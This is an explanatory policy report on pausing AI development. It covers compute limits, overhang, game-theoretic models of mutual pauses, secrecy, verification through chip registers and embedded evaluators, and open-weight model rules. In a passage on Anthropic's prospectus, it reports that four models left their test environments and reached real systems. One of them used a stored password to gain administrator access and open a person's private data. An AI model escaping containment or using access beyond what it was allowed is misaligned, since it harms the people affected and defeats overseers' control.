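If finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, a strict enough limit on compute could slow that research as well as the training of large models. Barnett, who also co-wrote the proposal for a global Halt, examined how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each, he estimated the total number of operations in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware.

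Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations to train on a machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the smallest run that would need approval under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips per developer would also have allowed about half.

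A limit on total operations would block different research than a limit on the number of chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. But some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, one of these, is a method for dividing a model's training among many chips. It required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight chips would have blocked it even though a limit on total operations would have allowed it.

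Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count doesn't show that progress would have continued at half its old speed, because some innovations matter much more than others and some depend on earlier ones. He also counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers under a strict limit might have used their compute more carefully and found more than the count suggests.

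Research also requires more computation over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and around 10^24 operations, which is also the treaty's ceiling for training runs. A limit that would have had little effect on research in 2020 could therefore slow it in 2028.

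The study covers only pretraining at companies that published their methods. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which has since become a much larger part of AI development, or about secret discoveries at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The case that slower compute growth causes long delays

Other evidence suggests that research depends heavily on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

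Their model has two parts. An AI system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under these assumptions, algorithmic progress eventually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in compute for experiments. The two parts combine into a simple rule:

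growth in time horizon = a constant × growth in research compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. If compute stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards zero, because algorithms could not keep improving at the old rate without ever more compute for experiments.

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come from slower compute growth, without any rule against training.

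Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but the amount of training compute differs. As predicted, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments.

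People who expect research to continue during a pause mainly dispute that second assumption. It rules out rapid progress from software alone, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms on a fixed number of chips. If AI labour can replace much of the compute that experiments need, stopping chip purchases would delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

Their result and Barnett's count could both be right, because small experiments can produce many useful ideas while most of the gains come from testing those ideas on more and more chips. In that case, a pause that allowed chip purchases to continue would slow research only slightly, while a freeze on chip purchases would slow it more each year.

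### When unbuilt factories and power plants extend the delay

Larger AI infrastructure projects take longer to build. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the time between planning an investment and using the result.

| What a developer needs | Size of investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
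| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time it takes to build a cluster. Epoch AI calculated that these longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, the date on the existing trend, to around 2035. A company in a hurry can sometimes build faster. Musk's xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal.

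New data centres and factories take two to five years to open, so orders placed before a pause would keep adding compute during it, creating an overhang. If investors stopped starting new projects during the pause, the resulting shortage might begin only after training had resumed.

Suppose, in the worked example, that developers place no new orders during a 12-month pause and that everything they buy takes two years to arrive. Compute still grows by a factor of 2.2 a year for two years after the pause begins, because earlier orders are still arriving. It then stays level for a year and resumes growing at the same rate.

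| Distance of milestone | Delay if orders continue | Delay if orders stop for a year | Delay if compute stops growing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.4 months | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| 3 years | 1.6 months | 7.7 months | 12 months |
| 4 years | 0.8 months | 10.2 months | 12 months |

A year without new chip orders barely delays a milestone two years away, because nearly all the chips for it are already on their way. It adds more than nine months to the wait for a milestone four years away. Investors' decisions during a pause could therefore matter more in the long run than the ban on training itself.

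Developers could recover some of that time by ordering more than usual after the pause. The capacity of chip factories and power plants would limit how fast they could do so, particularly if builders had also postponed new ones.

Stopping AI investment wouldn't stop all improvement in hardware either. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) points out that advances across many industries make computing cheaper, and these may continue while AI stands still. According to the figure Barnett uses, AI training hardware has provided about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year as the year before. If chip makers kept up that rate without money from AI customers, the same budget would buy about 1.7 times as much computing after a two-year freeze.

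Continuing to build data centres may also be in the public interest. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and economic growth, but would need more data centres. A government that stopped construction to prevent an overhang would give up some of those benefits.

### How growing compute weakens an agreement between rivals

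When two countries pause together, each also needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan models how growing compute affects that time. He starts from an AI Futures Project plan under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

In the model, one country is six months ahead of another. Both freeze their capabilities and continue safety research, while their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice the original lead because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

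ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) similarly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. It predicts that limits on American compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

A year into Gan's pause, neither country has better models than before, but the follower has four times as much compute. A secret project would now take only 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it would take 5.7 months.

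The countries can still keep the agreement if inspectors are likely enough to catch a cheat in time. Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the result is a race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of being caught, p, satisfies:

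1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5

This gives a chance of about 32%. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must find evidence faster to keep the chance that high, which makes monitoring more expensive. Each country is better off by 1.5 under an agreement than in a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months since the pause began | Time for a secret project to catch up | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Is the agreement still worth it? |
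|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the planned 60-month pause. After that, both countries would be better off racing than paying for enough inspections.

Gan also changed the assumptions one at a time.

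| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a cheat | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
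| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | It can't begin |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and each country will give up more to preserve it. Cooperation is harder to preserve between near-equals, because a follower with the same compute could cover a six-month lead in 4.4 months, even on the first day of a pause.

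Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than the 2.2 times a year in the worked example. At the slower rate, compute would take about 33 months to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months, so the agreement could last correspondingly longer. If both countries stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay near 12 months, and compute growth would not cause the agreement to expire. Limiting investment would then make the pause more stable and reduce the overhang at the end.

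The 18.9-month figure depends on values Gan chose for illustration and is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. In the basic example, governments expect a 10% chance of catastrophe if they cooperate and 40% if they race. When Gan used the much higher risks of racing in his own simulations, cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it from cheating.

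Cheating might also achieve less than the model assumes. In one simulation, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models during a 36-month pause, but once the leader restarts, it still develops the most advanced AI first. A secret project would succeed only if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

### When an early pause reduces risk and a late one increases it

An overhang can affect the danger itself. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If development continues at full speed, there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during this period. Both numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters put the risk much lower.

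The danger comes from keeping a dangerous model in use, which adds risk every month, and from moving to more capable models, which adds risk with each step. A pause removes the risk from new steps while it lasts, but the existing model stays in use and keeps adding risk.

Gan first assumes that a pause teaches researchers nothing about safety. A 12-month pause at the start adds a year with the weakest and least dangerous model. The laboratory restarts with four times as much compute, so it spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models than it would without the pause. This lowers the risk by more than the extra year raises it, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%.

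A late pause raises the risk because the laboratory spends an extra year with a much more dangerous model and has fewer levels left to move through quickly. Any 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 has this effect.

By these equations, the pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about 5.2 months, while one at month 12.8 delays it by about 9.6 months. But in this example, a dangerous model already exists during the later pause's extra months, and nobody learns anything from the added delay.

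The benefit of the early pause depends on the model's doubtful assumption that a step to a more capable system is equally dangerous whether developers take it in a month or a day. If rushing causes mistakes, faster progress after the restart could increase the risk, as people who worry about overhang expect. Gan acknowledges that an early pause could then backfire.

### What safety research adds

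In Gan's model, safety research affects the chance of catastrophe much more than the overhang does. If the laboratory moves its research compute to safety for the first 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. What it learns during the pause lowers the risk from every later model, so the benefit remains even if capabilities eventually catch up with the old trend.

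Growing compute makes this plan easier. At full speed, the laboratory uses half its compute to improve capabilities. A year later it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the same schedule with an eighth of them. It could use the rest for customers or more safety research. The extra compute built up during a pause speeds up AI development only if developers can spend it on capabilities, so a limit on research compute after the restart could preserve the full 12-month delay.

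Pausing together may help even more. In Gan's simulations of two rival countries, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. A mutual pause with safety research reduces that risk to 27% if it lasts one year and 7% if it lasts two. But these two figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the most advanced AI. If the other country continues and remains dangerous, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% risk.

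All these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could reduce a 75% risk to about 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, only the small and uncertain effects of timing would remain.

Research on today's models might also be less useful than research on later ones. In a version where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes irrelevant, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. A pause beginning then reduces the risk from 75% to 27%, while one at the start reduces it to 30%.

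## Would a pause push AI development into secrecy?

When two rivals agree to pause, each has to know whether the other has stopped. Opponents of a pause argue that a ban would make this harder to verify, because developers who now sell their models and describe them in public would have a reason to hide them.

The 2023 essay that warned of sudden jumps in capability also made this argument. It assumed that one or more Western countries would pause while the rest of the world did not. Some laboratories would then keep working illegally inside the pausing countries, and the researchers least worried about safety would join developers elsewhere. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI investment to get ahead while they could. Enforcement would become harder every year as training hardware got cheaper.

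In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) agrees that a lasting halt would have to be global, and that governments would join only if they could check on their rivals. He thinks they could make such checks if they prepared soon. For example, few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed.

The essay argued that a global pause was both unlikely and undesirable, because governments would have too much to gain from cheating and an authority strong enough to stop them might become a permanent tyranny. How realistic the fear of tyranny is depends on how many people the authority would have to watch. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, because such a cluster would need roughly two and a half to five years to reach the treaty's ceiling for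 a training run. The monitoring would not affect ordinary computer owners, but Barnett suggests that officials could track AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, the monitoring would have to reach many more people.

### Hidden, undisclosed and relocated work

One form of secrecy, an illegal hidden project, appeals most to an organisation that can benefit from a model without selling it. A government could use one for intelligence or weapons without ever admitting that it exists. A company normally earns money by selling access, which it would struggle to do with a forbidden model, although it could use the model privately to prepare for the end of the pause. Both would have to weigh the gain against the risk of discovery. In Gan's example, a chance of about one in three that inspectors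 would catch a cheat in time was enough to deter a country.

Companies also do lawful work that they don't disclose. They may think a model is unsafe to release, want to protect their methods from competitors, or want to avoid attention from regulators. This already happens without a pause, but a halt on releases would add to it. Developers usually publish test results when they launch a model, so if they could train models but not launch them, they would have fewer occasions to tell the public about their work.

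Work can also move to another country, as data-centre construction moved from Singapore to Johor. Developers move to continue legally, and the host government may attract them with land, power or subsidies. Such work can remain public. Companies announced their projects in Johor, and banks publicly financed them. Outsiders would learn much less if the work moved to a country with few disclosure rules, or to one whose government treated AI as a military matter.

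### How a large project becomes visible

A company that needs billions of dollars has to tell somebody what the money is for. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was still privately owned and published no accounts, but outsiders learned about some of its largest deals. A contract to pay Elon Musk's xAI a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity appeared in SpaceX's share filing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record* (2026). A chip lease of about $36 billion became known while banks were looking for other lenders to share the financing.

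The table shows which signs would remain if a developer stayed private, and which would remain if a government paid for the project.

| Sign | Privately owned developer | State-funded project |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own share filings | Disappear | Disappear |
| Filings by suppliers and partners | Remain if those companies are listed | Mostly disappear if suppliers are state-owned or the contracts are classified |
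| Loans and bonds | Remain, because outside lenders want information | Disappear if the money comes from the state budget |
| Chip sales | Remain | Remain for imported chips, but weaken if the country makes its own |
| Construction | Remains visible from satellites | Remains visible, though its purpose may be unclear |
| Electricity use | Remains | Remains, though the grid operator may keep the data secret |

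Private ownership therefore hides less than state funding does. OpenAI has no listed shares, yet investors knew about Nvidia's plan to guarantee its Ohio lease and sold Nvidia shares in response, weeks before OpenAI announced the deal. A pause could still reduce disclosure if it lowered the value of AI companies and led more of them to delay listing their shares. The public would then go without the filings that listed companies make, even if no company broke the law.

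A project that trains a model leaves larger signs than one that only runs a model. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on only a few. The next table gives a rough comparison, using the treaty's 16-chip limit for the small cluster and the hardware price from Scher and colleagues. It allows 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

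| Activity | H100 chips | Hardware cost | Power | Homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 150 megawatts | 110,000 |
| Smaller frontier training run | 10,000 | $310 million | 15 megawatts | 11,000 |
| Running a finished model | 16 | $500,000 | 24 kilowatts | 18 |

Anthropic has commented that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. That is hard to accept for the first row of the table but much more convincing for the last, where the electricity use is about that of a small apartment building.

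A government could pay for the $3.1 billion cluster in the first row without the public noticing. American intelligence programmes received about $106 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and the government publishes little more than the totals. The cluster would take about 3% of that budget. Matching Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, which ran at about $40 billion a year, would take more than a third.

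Governments have hidden large projects before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, but Soviet spies did. A pause agreement depends more on what rival governments can discover than on what the public can, and those governments have sources that investors and journalists lack.

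The physical signs also shrink over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 16 after about eight years at the lowest rate, or after just over two years at the highest. Neither rate is certain to last, especially during a pause, but Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

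### What laboratories kept private in 2026

AI laboratories kept much of their work private in 2026, even though no law required them to pause. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR said the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

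Outsiders had missed some of the acceleration because they could see only released models. METR's report covered three models that Anthropic had not released, with training runs that ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The report also listed an unreleased model from 2022, when Anthropic was small and hardly anyone was discussing a pause. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June.

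Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report for which more than two dozen people described internal discussions at the two companies. Staff had debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all, because they worried that the models were becoming too powerful to control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Staff can still build on it, and the public has less chance to notice when something goes wrong.

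The unrestricted race has therefore already produced much of the lawful secrecy that opponents expect from a pause, though a pause could produce more.

Anthropic's delayed training run offers evidence on both sides of this question. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original date and won't see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to start. But the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

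The same filing also disclosed that four models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and opened a person's private data. Anthropic had told the affected organisations but not the public.

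Anthropic disclosed these events under securities law because they could affect the value of its shares. The law would not necessarily require a company to disclose a training run that broke a pause but posed no obvious financial risk, and it doesn't give investors the records they would need to confirm when a run began. It also reveals much more about a company that is about to sell shares to the public than about one that can raise money from a few private investors.

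### Evaluators inside the laboratories

One way to check such claims is to give outsiders permanent access to the laboratory. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit "embedded evaluators" with roughly the access of an employee. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated safety practices, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November he wanted this in law. His second essay lists it as one of five principles for AI legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing.

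Anthropic began with METR, an outside evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

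An evaluator with this access could probably confirm the training delay by looking at what Anthropic's chips were doing in November and December. It could also check the 14-day waiting period by listing every job that used a new model during its first two weeks and deciding which ones were capabilities research. Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work from the waiting period, and currently decides for itself which category a job belongs to. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone who will make these checks.

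METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from the embedded programme, shows how much a company can still withhold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

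McCandlish's second reason would still apply during a pause, because evaluators who published an efficient training method would make it easier for someone else to train a model in secret. But an evaluator can report that a company ran no forbidden training without explaining how the company trains its models. Evaluators would avoid much of the conflict by publishing their findings on compliance and giving the technical evidence only to a regulator.

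Keeping evaluators independent is a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on AI companies for free access to their models, according to KSL. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at six companies. A company that wanted to break a voluntary pause could presumably end its evaluators' access first, although that would be a warning sign.

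Evaluators are most useful for finding lawful work that a cooperating company doesn't disclose, but they can't find a project at an organisation that has never given them access.

### How governments could check each other

To find projects outside the known laboratories, governments would have to track the chips they use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a way to do this. Governments would first limit who may own advanced chips and how much computation they may use. Sellers would have to check buyers' identities, as banks do with customers, and record each change of ownership in a global register. Auditors would then compare the register with the chips they found in data centres. If a factory had made 50,000 chips and the auditors could locate only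 45,000, they would know that 5,000 were missing and who had owned them last.

The plan also includes chips that limit computation to a set amount or that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these hardware controls aren't ready for use.

Barnett thinks new chips are fairly easy to track because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track. Large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips may leave no records. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand, as forest owners in North Carolina cut trees before restrictions arrived.

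Even a nearly complete register of chips could miss enough for a large project. Suppose the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them. The other 1% would be 200,000 chips, twice the number used in the large training run in the table above. They would matter much less if spread among thousands of owners than if one government had them all. To limit the problem, Barnett suggests selling small customers access to chips over the internet instead of the chips themselves, and building new chips that report their location whenever they operate.

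Finding a chip doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it. Satellite images can show cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. Researchers are developing ways to tell the difference from outside the software, so that a company wouldn't have to show inspectors its customers' data or its code. Barnett describes this work as early, and the methods would have to work even if a government tried to defeat them.

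If rivals didn't trust the monitoring, they could demand a full list of what the chips were running. As a last resort, owners could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but it would end the sales that make a training ban affordable. Better monitoring would therefore protect AI companies' revenue as well as the agreement.

Military sites would be especially sensitive, because a government would have to convince its rivals that it had no secret AI project there. Barnett thinks rivals could settle some questions without a full inspection, using satellite images, electricity supplies and records of chip purchases. Some doubt would remain, since a military base may have good reasons for using a lot of power.

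The best time to begin inspections is before anyone has trained a model too dangerous to use. Once such a model exists, its owner can't prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because a copy could be hidden, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster big enough to run the model, and there are far more of those than clusters big enough to train one.

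### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-known example of a ban that failed to stop a secret programme. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it didn't provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

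The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation and did some genuine medical research. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the highest estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people in the 1980s.

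In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

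Opponents of a pause can reasonably take this as a warning about what a government can hide. The state paid for everything, so there were no lenders or shareholders to inform. The laboratories also had a believable civilian purpose, as AI data centres would during a training ban.

A large AI training project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs a lot of power and thousands of chips, which only a few factories make. But a finished AI model would be as easy to hide as a collection of germs, and easier to copy.

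The Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker evidence that a ban creates secret work, because it had begun in the 1920s and was already secret when the ban was signed in 1972. It grew partly because genetic engineering promised new weapons, and many Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet officials that there was no American programme to match.

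Without the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union would probably have developed the same biological weapons in secret. But the ban gave it a stronger reason to disguise them, and gave other countries some false reassurance. An AI treaty without inspections could have the same effect. A government that trusted the treaty might spend the pause on slow safety research while its rival moved ahead.

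### A missile treaty with inspectors at the factory gate

Barnett cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, as evidence that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. The START treaties drew on the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of these missiles.

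Each side began by giving the other a list of its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors visited to check the list, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could later return at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia that had assembled one of the banned missiles and still made a permitted long-range missile that looked similar from the outside. They could X-ray large containers leaving the factory and have up to eight opened each year. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah.

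The inspectors at Votkinsk needed enough information to distinguish a forbidden product from a permitted one, but not the factory's designs. The Soviet Union could continue its legal production while they checked. Inspecting a data centre that is allowed to run models but not to train large ones is a similar problem.

The inspections had gaps. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied but not declared. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from about 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation. If it is correct, the most serious known violation began after inspections ended. Relations had also worsened by then, so the end of inspections may not have been the main cause.

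Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which can be copied as files. The treaty is therefore a better guide to monitoring chips and large data centres than to monitoring finished models.

### Which designs would increase secrecy

If AI development is unrestricted, no training run is illegal, so a ban can only increase the number of illegal, hidden projects. It is more useful to compare how much outsiders would know about AI development as a whole with and without a pause. At present, no government has a right to inspect another's data centres, and companies decide what to publish about most of their unreleased models.

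| Type of pause | Secrecy compared with a race | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company's voluntary delay | About the same | The company still decides what to disclose |
| A halt on releases only | Higher | Developers keep training but have fewer reasons to describe new models |
| A training ban in one country | Higher if work moves to less open countries | The pausing country loses its view of that work |
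| A ban on building data centres | About the same | Training can continue as before at existing sites |
| A treaty without inspections | Higher | Cheating governments have more to hide, and rivals gain no right to look |
| A treaty with a chip register and inspections | Lower for large projects, uncertain for small ones | Rivals can examine sites that are closed to them today |

A few extra rules would change some of these results. A release halt could make development more open than it is now if developers had to report every large model they trained and admit evaluators they hadn't chosen. Under a national training ban, the government would lose sight of less development if it also required companies to report work by their foreign subsidiaries. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help in either case. A defector exposed the Soviet programme, and thousands of people work at the leading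 laboratories.

An inspected treaty would also have to require more openness about AI activity than about methods. Data centres would become more open, because inspectors need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is training a forbidden model. But AI science would become less open under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would restrict research into better algorithms.

Whether owners cooperate may depend on money. If they can register their chips and keep serving customers, they risk losing that income by hiding them. A rule that also banned inference would remove that income, and a chip that can't legally earn anything is worth more to its owner unregistered.

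## What would happen to openly released models?

To release an open-weight model, a developer has to train it and then publish the weights. A pause could forbid either step. Most proposals focus on restricting training, which by itself would end new open releases above the permitted size.

### What a treaty and a US bill would forbid

The treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10^24 operations, whether or not a developer plans to publish the model. Recent open-weight models are well over that limit. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24.

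The treaty also limits what researchers may share. Member countries "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and forbidden help includes "funding", "teaching" and "publishing". A laboratory could therefore break the rules by describing a much cheaper training method, even if it had never used it on a large model.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, so they try to prevent large improvements to them. Their proposal would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, less than 2% of what Kimi K2.5 needed.

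The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would affect even people who only hold a copy of a model. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of six listed traits is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in Reason. The commentary concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

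Everyone who downloads an open-weight model possesses a copy, so a university could break the law just by storing a model with one of the listed traits on a server. Sanders and Casar also count a system as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across many tasks. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so its developer would have to consider what others might turn it into.

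Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 after its release because Anthropic still controlled the model. A regulator couldn't do that with weights that thousands of people had downloaded, so it would have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before approving an open release.

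### Why developers might stop publishing anyway

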